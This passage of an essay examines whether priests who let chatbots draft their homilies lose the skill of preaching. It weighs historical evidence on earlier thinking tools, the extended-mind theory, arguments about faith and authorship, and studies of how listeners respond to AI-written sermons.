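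There is little direct evidence even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about deskilling only in the Polish study. The software in that study drew attention to things on a screen and wrote nothing, and *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that it wasn't generative AI. Computer scientists have paid the subject even less attention. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling.

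A diocese could run a useful study fairly cheaply. It could give 100 experienced priests a set of readings and three hours to write a homily without AI. It could then ask a randomly chosen half to use chatbot drafts for a year while the others wrote their own. At the end, all of them would write another homily unaided, and judges who didn't know which priests had used AI would score both homilies. If the chatbot group had declined, a third test after a few months of writing for themselves would show how much of the skill came back.

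## Did earlier tools for thinking weaken their users?

There is little evidence that earlier tools made people worse at thinking in general. Writing probably reduced how much people memorise, and satellite navigation may weaken their ability to find their own way. But children who use calculators usually learn arithmetic at least as well as those who don't. Older people who use computers and smartphones also tend to have fewer problems with memory and thinking than those who don't.

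Many people take this record as a reason not to worry about chatbots. They say humans have always moved mental work into things outside their heads, and that we can do so much because of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self*, wrote that this habit "releases us from the limitations of our animal brains". On that view, a priest who uses a chatbot is doing what people did when they started making lists.

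### Writing

The best-known objection to a thinking tool is more than 2,000 years old. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato (1914, in Harold North Fowler's translation) has Socrates tell a story about Theuth, the Egyptian inventor of letters. Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that Theuth is too fond of his invention to judge it, and predicts that writing will make people forgetful because they "will not practice their memory". In another translation, Thamus says people won't need to "exercise their memories", which is very close to Leo's argument. The letter attributed to Plato that Leo cites in his encyclical makes a different point, that people come to understand things slowly.

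Thamus also complains that readers will seem to know much more than they do. Marinaccio (2026) thinks this warning was premature for books but that AI "thoroughly vindicates" it by completing the "conceit of wisdom" that Thamus feared. As a small example, the school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. But overrating one's knowledge and losing an ability are separate problems, and either can occur without the other.

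Thamus was probably right that people would memorise less. In a society without writing, people have to remember anything they want to keep, and some performers could recite very long poems. Few literate people can do that now, but writing lets them keep far more than anyone could remember, compare two accounts side by side, and find the mistake in an argument they made last week. As Margondai and colleagues point out, people don't generally think that literacy diminished the human mind. But this is a historical judgment made by literate people, without any tests of the Egyptians' memories before and after they learned to write.

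Writing also gave people new mental work to do. A preacher who drafts on paper can develop a much longer line of thought than one who improvises, because he can look back at his second paragraph while he works on his fifth. Writing therefore made possible the skill that a priest would lose by having a chatbot draft his homilies. A tool can take away one kind of mental exercise and make room for a harder one, and defenders of AI expect AI to do the same.

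### Calculators

Parents and teachers worried that calculators would stop children from learning arithmetic. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies of classroom calculator use in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. According to Margondai and colleagues, both analyses found that calculators improved students' skills in carrying out operations and solving problems. NCTM's *Calculator Use*, a summary of nearly 200 studies for American mathematics teachers, reports that calculators did not harm skills and improved students' understanding of mathematical concepts.

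These results matter for Leo's argument only where the students took their tests without calculators, since a calculator clearly helps with sums while students are using it.

The benefits also depend on how schools use calculators. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises that they help if teachers also teach mental methods. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, the review behind this advice concluded that calculators don't "in general" harm arithmetic, but that primary school pupils shouldn't use them every day, while older pupils could use them more freely. Bethany Rittle-Johnson, a psychologist who studied the question with Alexander Kmicikewycz, thought children should first learn to work out answers on their own. After that, she thought calculators were fine, even for basic multiplication, according to Vanderbilt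 University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008).

Calculators have a good record partly because schools made children practise without them. A seminary could require similar practice, but nobody requires a parish priest to write one homily in four without AI.

The record on calculators also contrasts with the experiment in which school students learned less mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. One likely reason is that a calculator only carries out the operation a student chooses. The student still has to decide whether a question about a train journey calls for multiplication or division. The chatbot would read the question, choose the method and give the answer, leaving the student nothing to practise.

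Most of these studies were about children who were still learning, so they can't show what happens to an adult who learned long division at ten and has used a calculator for 40 years. He may well have forgotten the method, but few people would call that a decline in his intelligence, and he could probably relearn it in an afternoon.

### Search engines and satellite navigation

In 2011 Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up later, a finding that became known as the "Google effect". Other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of the study, including in a large project that repeated social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Margondai and colleagues therefore mention it as part of the subject's history but don't count it as evidence.

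A failed replication doesn't prove there is no effect, and a similar idea appears in other research. New Scientist describes a 2018 study of people who photographed objects in a museum, and interprets it as showing that they had unconsciously relied on their phones instead of their own memory.

Even a reliable Google effect wouldn't show that people had lost any ability. Someone who doesn't bother to learn a phone number because his phone has stored it might still be able to learn it if he had to. To support Leo's argument, researchers would have to show that people who search constantly become worse at remembering things when they try.

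Dahmani and Bohbot's 2020 study of satellite navigation comes closer to showing that a tool weakened its users. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory of the kind that relies on the hippocampus, the part of the brain that differed in London's taxi drivers. Their spatial memory also declined more steeply over the next three years. Unlike the short chatbot experiments, this study found a decline over years in what people could do for themselves.

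The study is still weak evidence. Only a small group took part in the follow-up, and nobody assigned people to use GPS or do without it. People who easily get lost have more reason to use GPS, which could explain GPS users' poorer spatial memory. If their sense of direction was already getting worse, that could also explain some of the decline.

If GPS did cause the decline, it weakened people's ability to navigate, not their intelligence. GPS also plans the entire route, though the driver still steers and brakes, much as a priest who uses a chatbot's homily still delivers it.

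### Older people who use computers

The largest body of evidence against alarm comes from studies of people who took up computers as adults and are now old enough to be at risk of dementia. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) tested two opposing predictions. The "digital dementia" hypothesis predicts that a lifetime of using technology makes people's thinking worse. The "technological reserve" hypothesis, which is related to cognitive reserve, predicts that technology encourages habits that protect the mind.

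A meta-analysis combined 57 studies covering 411,430 adults over 50. People who used digital technology were much less likely to have cognitive impairment, with an odds ratio of 0.42. At that ratio, if 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, nine or ten in every 100 users would be. Users' rate of cognitive decline was also about a quarter lower. None of the studies found that technology raised the risk of dementia.

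Healthy people may simply use more technology, which could explain the link. A retired accountant with good eyesight and a comfortable pension is more likely to own a laptop than a poor man of the same age in the early stages of dementia. *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults* (Benge and Scullin, 2026) reports that only some of the studies adjusted for such differences, 22 for health and 15 for socio-economic status. The link remained after these adjustments, so wealth or health is unlikely to explain all of it. But undiagnosed dementia could still explain part of it, as it could in the studies of mental activity in old age. In Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults*, Benge stresses that "correlation is not causation".

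An American study that followed older people for several years shows how hard it is to tell cause from effect. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, people who started banking or shopping online went on to decline more slowly in one area, orientation, which includes knowing today's date. People who stopped shopping online declined faster in memory. Shopping online may have kept their memories in practice, or they may have stopped because their memories were already failing.

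The link may also be weaker than Benge and Scullin's figure suggests. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, pooled 25 studies of internet use alone and found an odds ratio of 1.49, where a figure above 1 means better thinking among users. When they adjusted for disappointing studies that researchers may have left unpublished, the ratio fell to 1.11. If half of non-users scored above a certain mark on a test, about 60% of users would do so under the first ratio and about 53% under the second. The correction is rough, because the studies varied so much that they might have looked lopsided even if none were missing.

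Even if technology does protect people, Scullin's explanation makes his results hard to use against Leo. In Experience Life, a health magazine, he recalls older people complaining that computers were frustrating and hard to learn, and suggests that this difficulty may have been good for their brains. He told Scientific American that this generation had used their devices for stimulating activities such as doing puzzles, reading news and talking to friends. Earlier research had linked television, which takes much less mental effort, with a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease.

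That is an argument for mental exercise. It gives a 70-year-old priest a reason to learn to use a chatbot, and perhaps to argue with it about a parable, but no reason to expect any benefit from having it write his homily, since that takes little effort at first and even less with practice.

We also can't learn much about generative AI from these results, because the studies measured use of computers, smartphones and the internet, and the most recent came out in 2024. The participants had also spent decades reading, writing and working things out before they owned any of these devices.

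### Is a reliable tool part of the mind?

Some philosophers would object that all this research wrongly treats the tool and the thinker as separate. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that the mind can extend beyond the brain, a view known as the extended mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their main example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's brain does for her, so it is part of his mind.

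The example rests on their parity principle, quoted in *Extended active inference*: something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking were it done inside the head.

This is a serious challenge to the exercise argument because it undermines the usual test of harm, which is to take the tool away and see how well the person manages. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, testing his memory without it is no fairer than testing Inga's with part of her brain switched off. By the same reasoning, a priest who preaches well with a chatbot and badly without it has moved part of his ability into the chatbot rather than lost it. Leo's test of whether he could manage if AI "disappeared tomorrow" would be like asking how well he could manage after a stroke.

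Clark (2025) applies the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and that he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI.

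Clark, the best-known defender of the extended mind, still sees risks in offloading. He told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who use their brains less may then hand over even more of their thinking. He also worries that people who depend on online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable. So even he takes Leo's test seriously, if only because a company's servers are less dependable than a notebook in one's pocket.

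Philosophers who favour "embedded" cognition reject the theory. They accept that people think with the help of their surroundings but deny that any of those surroundings are literally part of the mind, as *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains.

One can also accept the theory and doubt that it covers chatbots. Clark and Chalmers count a tool as part of the mind only if it is reliably available and easy to use, and the person trusts what it supplies without checking, as Otto trusts his notebook. Margondai and colleagues argue that people shouldn't trust a chatbot in that way, since it can give wrong answers that sound confident, so someone who uses one well is consulting it and hasn't extended his mind. A priest who reads out whatever the chatbot gives him comes closer to meeting the trust condition than one who checks every line, so the theory would best defend the priest whom Leo has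 most reason to worry about.

Otto had already lost much of his memory, so the notebook helped him without weakening an ability he still had. Inga, whose memory works, might remember fewer addresses after a year of relying on a notebook. The example doesn't show whether the notebook would be worth that loss to her, and most priests are more like Inga. Otto also wrote the notebook himself, so reading it gives him back something he once learned, but a priest may find a thought in a chatbot's homily that he has never had.

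### Does it matter that AI composes?

The usual reply to the historical argument is that generative AI is a different kind of tool. Writing stores words and calculators do sums, but people still have to compose and reason. A chatbot can do both, and it adapts to its user.

| Tool | What it takes over | What the user still decides | Effect on unassisted ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Storing words | What to say, and in what order | Probably less memorising, though nobody measured it |
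| Calculator | Carrying out operations | Which operation to use | Usually none or positive, if children also learn mental methods |
| Search engine | Finding and storing facts | What to look for and what to do with it | Unclear, since parts of the main study didn't replicate |
| Satellite navigation | Choosing the route | Where to go | Possibly worse navigation |
| Chatbot that writes whole drafts | Choosing a point, ordering it, wording it | What to ask for, whether to accept it | Mixed, and mostly tested on learners |

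The table gives the reply some support. Among the older tools, satellite navigation shows the clearest sign of harm, and it makes more of its user's decisions than a calculator does. But the evidence for that harm is one study with a small follow-up, so the pattern could easily disappear with better evidence.

It also shows that composing isn't the dividing line between tools that weaken their users and tools that don't. Planning a route is a kind of reasoning, and people handed it to machines long before ChatGPT. Handing over composition doesn't always harm people either. The people who learned from AI-written cover letters had to write the next letter themselves, but a priest who accepts a finished homily every week never writes his own.

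A better reason to think chatbots are different is that they can often do the harder tasks that older tools usually left to people. Chiara Scarampi, a neuroscientist at the University of Geneva, told Scientific American that offloading isn't inherently harmful and can free people for "more complex tasks". A calculator could find 15% of a number, but people still had to decide whether a business should borrow money. A priest might have a chatbot look up a Greek word so that he has time to think about what the passage means. He can then ask the chatbot that question too, so he does the harder work only if he chooses to.

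Composing may produce thoughts as well as record them. In *Re-sourcing the Mind*, an essay on writing and chatbots in his newsletter The Convivial Society, Michael says he planned a brief piece that grew as he wrote it. He takes this as a sign that putting things into words is "itself generative". Many preachers have probably found their main point halfway through a draft. If so, a priest who gives a chatbot his finished idea to write up may miss a better one he would have had while writing. But *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that a chatbot's answer can prompt a student to see a problem differently or ask a new question, so composing isn't the only way to reach new ideas.

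The philosophy paper *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that the older idea of extended cognition doesn't fully capture what happens when people draw or write with generative AI, and coins a new term for it. The paper lists "creative atrophy" as a possible risk, not as something it observed.

Margondai and colleagues likewise call the reply a hypothesis with early and limited support. They want researchers to follow people over long periods and to separate those who use AI for storage from those who use it for composition. Such a study could compare priests who use a chatbot only to find and keep material with priests who also have it write their drafts. If both groups could still write a decent homily alone after several years, the reply would be wrong, and chatbots would belong in the same category as calculators and notebooks.

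Until someone does this, the history of earlier tools is more reassuring about a sixty-year-old priest who learned to write homilies without a chatbot than about a seminarian who may have had one since school.

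## If preachers did lose the skill, what would be lost?

A priest who could no longer write a homily would lack a skill he sometimes needs when no chatbot can help, such as at a deathbed. He might also read, pray and think about his parishioners less, though he could keep up those habits in other ways. Leo's main objection, the faith argument, doesn't depend on the priest losing any ability.

The fifth step of the exercise argument is that the loss matters. Many lost skills don't matter. Hardly anyone minds, for example, that few people can still use a slide rule. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy paper, tries to explain why some losses matter and others don't. It starts by observing that pocket calculators and robot vacuum cleaners seem harmless, while something seems wrong with asking a chatbot whom to date or having it write one's first academic essay.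 It draws on debates about the aims of education to argue that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills".

Writing homilies might be a fundamental skill for a priest, though it hardly is for most people. He may need it to do his job, or writing them may make him a better priest.

### When he can't ask a chatbot

Priests often have to speak without preparation. A dying man's daughter may ask why God is letting this happen. The Church provides prayers for the dying but no answer to her question, and the priest can't reasonably stop to look for one on his phone.

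Writing homilies plausibly helps a preacher prepare for emergencies such as a deathbed, because he practises connecting scripture to particular people's troubles in plain words. But practice mostly improves the task people practise, so visiting the dying would probably prepare him better. These occasions also call for a few honest sentences rather than ten minutes of structured argument. If emergencies were the only reason to keep the skill, he could write just enough homilies each year to stay capable.

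A priest also has to judge whether a chatbot's draft is sound. Michigan Public warns that AI can make up entire biblical quotations. A priest needs to know the Bible well to catch a made-up quotation, but he can keep up that knowledge by reading.

Fitting a draft to the parish is harder. Working Preacher's *Preaching and AI*, a guide for preachers, criticizes AI sermons for sounding like an "anybody" message to "generic" people. Paul Hoffman, a pastor in Rhode Island, asked Michigan Public whether AI knows about the miscarriage, the divorce or the abuse in a congregation. A priest could type some of this into a chatbot, but he would be giving a company things people had told him in confidence. So even an excellent chatbot would lack some of what ought to shape the homily. If a cheerful paragraph about children would hurt a woman who has just miscarried, the priest has to notice the problem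 and write something better. This is a stronger practical reason to keep the skill than emergencies are, because the need could arise on any Sunday.

### Does writing homilies make a better priest?

In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that technology can cause "moral deskilling", in which people's moral skills weaken just as their practical ones can. Noticing that a paragraph will hurt someone is a moral skill, and a priest practises it when he imagines his listeners as he writes.

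Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, takes up Vallor's idea and distinguishes skills from capacities. A skill is expertise at something like basket-weaving or coding, and losing one may be harmless, since people can spend the time learning another. Our core capacities are the abilities to know, create, form meaningful relationships and use our willpower. Ferdman thinks losing these is always bad, because using them well is part of living a good life. She borrows an example from other philosophers, in which standing on the summit of Everest is valuable because of the climb, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses most of the value.

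This gives Leo a reason to mind the loss even if the machine's homilies are just as good, which the muscle comparison does not. Unlike his warning about burying our talents, it doesn't require belief in God. Kurt Gerhard, an Episcopal pastor in New York, gave The Washington Times a reason closer to Leo's. He uses AI to review his sermon drafts, but feels that having it do what he was called to do would mean not acknowledging his gifts.

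But a priest doesn't write homilies mainly for his own benefit. Similarly, a mountain rescuer should take a helicopter even if climbing would be a greater achievement, because the injured climber matters more. If a borrowed homily helped parishioners more than one the priest wrote himself, he would have to weigh their benefit against what he would gain from writing.

Ferdman also lists writing among the skills, next to basket-weaving. Composing a homily draws on all four capacities, but so does helping a couple through a crisis in their marriage. By her theory, a priest who stopped writing homilies would be diminished only if he also stopped doing most other demanding things. The fifth step therefore depends on the fourth, which is that nothing else he does replaces the exercise. She also says there is growing evidence that relying on AI erodes critical thinking and professional judgement,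 citing Gerlich's survey and the Polish colonoscopy study, but neither establishes this.

Her main point is that people can't be expected to resist deskilling by willpower alone. They develop a capacity slowly, through practice and with help from others who value it. If few people practise it, newcomers have fewer mentors and less reason to think it worth learning, so it declines further. She calls surroundings that hinder this learning "capacity-hostile environments". A young priest would be in one if he had three parishes to run and his older colleagues exchanged AI prompts rather than ideas.

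If Ferdman is right, asking individual priests to "resist the temptation" won't achieve much. A bishop could help more by giving them fewer Masses to say or arranging for them to prepare homilies together. AI companies probably won't help, because they have no apparent economic incentive to encourage people to use their products less, as Chalkidis and Søgaard argue. Churches haven't done much either. According to Christian Today's *Most pastors are using AI despite some concerns*, 64% of church leaders thought it important for churches to have an AI policy, but only 5% said their own church had one.

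Ignacio Amorós, the Spanish priest, gives a different reason for priests to do the work themselves. He told Martínez-Bordiú that the effort of searching, reading and reflecting "creates space for God", and that a priest who hands the whole search to an algorithm misses an intimate conversation with God. The priest would lose that conversation the first time he handed over the search, even if he remained an excellent writer. No experiment could test whether God speaks to priests while they search. But Amorós's objection applies less to a priest who prays over the readings for an hour before asking for a draft.

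Brad East, who teaches theology at a Christian university in Texas, told Michigan Public that "the drudgery is part of the point". He doesn't want pastors preaching from scripture if they don't read or study it themselves. That is a good reason to study, but it doesn't rule out help with the writing afterwards.

AI might even improve a preacher's study. Daniel Bogard, a rabbi in St Louis who teaches other rabbis to use AI, says he can understand a text better by arguing about it with AI than by studying alone. He compares this to chavrutah, the Jewish practice of debating a text with a partner. But a chatbot can at best help with part of chavrutah, because, as Bogard adds, chavrutah done well is really about understanding your partner, yourself and what it means to be human.

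### Could a priest do more good with the time?

Some clergy defend using AI because it frees them to counsel people or sit with the dying. In the earlier example, which used invented hours, a priest who took whole drafts from AI saved six hours per homily, or 300 hours a year. If his homilies stayed as good and he spent those hours with the sick, it would be hard to argue that his parish was worse off. He might also be better prepared for the dying man's daughter than a colleague who had spent the time at his desk.

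The best argument for AI-written homilies is that they would give priests more time to visit the sick, but priests may not get to use the time that way. A bishop who learned that his priests needed only two hours for a homily might give each of them another parish. The homilies may also get worse, and many parishioners hear from their priest only on Sunday. Six hours of visits might reach a dozen people, while a homily can reach several hundred.

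In Christianity Today, East considers and then rejects the argument that ministers should use AI to free up time for pastoral care. He notes that they already use email and Google Calendar, and asks whether AI could relieve them of other "busywork". The comparison works for scheduling, but writing a homily is busywork only if it doesn't matter who thinks it through.

Defenders can also point to bad preachers. Even Morin, who refuses to use chatbots, accepts that many homilies need serious improvement and that AI could enrich their content, organise them and perhaps shorten them. Brendan McGuire, the Silicon Valley priest who thinks a chatbot will beat a preacher who hasn't prepared, has a connection to the technology industry. He is a former executive, and Anthropic invited him to advise on an ethical framework for its chatbot Claude, according to Mares in *Meet the Silicon Valley priest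 advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics*. His comparison also sets a low bar, and those preachers could prepare instead of using a chatbot.

The argument is stronger for a priest who prepares conscientiously and still preaches badly after thirty years. His parishioners might well be better off with a good borrowed text, which Augustine allowed, and he has little skill to lose. But a 28-year-old who preaches badly may need more practice, which he wouldn't get if a chatbot wrote his homilies.

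### Does the preacher have to find his own words?

Louis Cameli, an 81-year-old priest of the Archdiocese of Chicago, makes the fullest case for the faith argument. In *Priests*, an article for America Magazine, Cameli (2026) agrees with Leo that AI can't share faith, but thinks the point "needs more development". He doesn't claim that AI writes badly. He once asked ChatGPT what he had said about synodality, a way of running the Church in which all its members listen to one another. In about a minute it produced a three-page report that summarised his work more accurately than he thought he could have.

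He objects that preaching shares a person, Jesus Christ, and passes from one believer to another. He quotes Thomas Aquinas's phrase about handing on to others what we have contemplated. He calls preaching "an act of intimacy" in which the priest reveals himself, and says parishioners know, at least intuitively, whether he believes what he is saying. Similarly, Jerusha Neal, who teaches preaching at Duke Divinity School, argues in Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025) that AI can't truly know a congregation or deliver a sermon as an act of love.

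This is a good argument against having a chatbot preach, but few priests want that. Whether a priest who believes can preach a homily that a chatbot drafted is a harder question. To rule that out, Cameli would also have to show that people can't share their faith in words someone else wrote. Priests do so at Mass when they recite a creed and prayers they didn't write, and a widow who reads a psalm at her husband's funeral can mean every word. If a priest prayed over a chatbot's draft, cut whatever he didn't believe and meant the rest, he would arguably be handing on what he had contemplated.

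Leo's defenders could reply that everyone knows the priest didn't write the creed, but parishioners take a homily as his own testimony. If he says he was afraid last night, he should really have been afraid. The faith argument is therefore strongest against made-up personal testimony and hiding the use of AI, and weaker against an AI draft that explains why a parable mentions a mustard seed.

Parishioners may also be worse at sensing a priest's faith than Cameli thinks. He wrote his article after a friend heard a well-organised, accurate homily and felt that AI had generated it. Cameli isn't sure why his friend thought so, and the priest may have written every word himself and read it out flatly.

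In *The Pastor as Romantic Author*, Plate and Hutson (2025) argue that when people call AI sermons "soulless", they are mostly applying the standards of nineteenth-century Romanticism, which valued sincere self-expression and solitary genius. Earlier Christians expected a preacher to be more like a herald, who faithfully delivers a message he has received, and they used printed sermon collections. Plate and Hutson would accept AI as a tool under a pastor's oversight but not as an independent author.

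An idea that became popular in the nineteenth century can still be true, and Cameli's sources are much older. But one of them, St Paul, supports the other side at least as well. Paul wrote that he "handed on" what he had received, which sounds like a herald. Cameli's own emphasis on self-disclosure and vulnerability sounds more Romantic.

Some preachers who have no interest in AI would also put less weight on the preacher's personality. In Plough's *Preaching with Power* (2025), Fleming Rutledge says that God is at work in preaching and that preachers don't speak "under our own strength". The interview's subtitle is a plea for preachers to spare us their anecdotes and opinions. Naomi Sease Carriker, the Lutheran pastor who decided not to preach her ChatGPT sermon, takes a similar thought further and asks why the Holy Spirit wouldn't work through AI. But believers can think God is able to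 work through a lazy homily and still expect priests to put effort into preaching.

A thought experiment in Reinke's *Authentic Preaching in the Age of AI* helps separate the faith argument from worries about quality. In it, a digital version of the Victorian preacher Charles Spurgeon gives sermons as good as the real ones, from prompts that church elders write. Anyone who still objects must object to something other than the quality of the sermon. But the example removes the human preacher as well as the human writer. Russell Moore, the editor of Christianity Today, wrote that a chatbot can research and write but that news like the Gospel "needs to be delivered by a human, in person", according to Fortune (2023). Taken literally, his requirement would exclude the digital Spurgeon but not a priest reading from ChatGPT.

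### What do listeners think?

Experiments can show whether listeners care who wrote a homily, though not whether the homily shares faith. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, reports three studies from before ChatGPT.

The first was at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, paid them 1,000 yen (about $8) each, and let them donate any of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the robot, 68% donated, compared with 80% of those who had heard a human. The visitors weren't randomly assigned, and those who had heard Mindar were less likely to believe in God. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

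The second study, of 239 visitors to a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed both problems by having a robot and a human give the same sermon on randomly chosen days. On the robot's days, visitors donated about a quarter less and found both the preacher and the temple less credible. The study lasted only two weeks, though, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

The third study is the most relevant to homilies because it was about who wrote the text. Jackson wrote a sermon, and the researchers showed it online to 274 Christians. They told some that a preacher had written it and others that AI had, and asked how they would feel if they heard it in church.

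| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | "A preacher wrote it" | "AI wrote it" |
|---|---|---|
| Religious commitment | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Author's credibility | 7.6 | 4.4 |

The difference in commitment is fairly small (d ≈ 0.4), but only the label had changed. The credibility score partly reflected whether people thought the author believed the message, so the result fits Leo's claim that parishioners want to see the preacher's own faith.

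However, nobody in these studies heard a priest they knew preach an AI draft that he believed. The label also affects only people who see it, so a priest who hides his use of AI avoids any loss of credibility until somebody finds out. Christian Today reports that 70% of respondents in its survey worried that AI could reduce congregants' trust in them.

Attitudes may also have changed since. In a November 2025 poll of 1,514 American adults, 34% of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, according to Christianity Daily. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 44% of 1,200 American churchgoers surveyed in September 2025 saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI to help prepare sermons, while 43% disagreed and 13% weren't sure. Men were more accepting than women (53% against 37%). But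 "help" could mean looking up a Greek word or writing the whole text, and the survey didn't include Catholics.

Newer research on listeners hasn't filled the gap. In *AI in the House of God*, Perera and Athukorala (2025) analysed thousands of YouTube comments on AI-led services, including one in Germany and one in Texas. But the commenters aren't typical parishioners, and most probably don't know the church involved.

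*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), a study of political writing, concludes that AI help gives readers a misleading impression of the writer. If it does the same in homilies, a priest could agree with every sentence of an AI-polished draft and still give his parishioners a false picture of his faith.

### Where the two arguments come apart

The exercise argument and the faith argument often give different answers about the same case.

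| Case | Exercise argument applies? | Faith argument applies? |
|---|---|---|
| A priest writes every homily himself but has stopped believing | No | Yes |
| A priest preaches one AI draft in a bad week, and means it | No | Disputed |
| A priest prays over an AI draft every week, and means it | Yes | Disputed |
| A priest preaches from a printed collection every week, and means it | Yes | Disputed |
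| A priest reads out AI drafts every week without caring what they say | Yes | Yes |
| A lawyer has AI write all her briefs | Yes | No |

A lawyer's client wants to win, whether or not the lawyer believes the brief, the written argument she gives the court. But if she can no longer build an argument herself, she may not know what to say when a judge interrupts her with a question, much as a priest who has lost the skill may not know what to say at a deathbed.

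Someone with no sympathy for the Church can therefore accept the exercise argument. The writer Matthew Dicks, a harsh critic of the Church, does so in *The Pope is right. I don't say that very often*. He writes that continually using AI for self-expression "makes you a little more stupid every day", a claim that goes far beyond the evidence. Yet he is happy to use AI for research, brainstorming and even contracts. Brainstorming exercises the mind too, so the exercise argument can't fully explain where he draws the line. He seems to want people to speak for themselves, which is close to a secular version of the faith argument.
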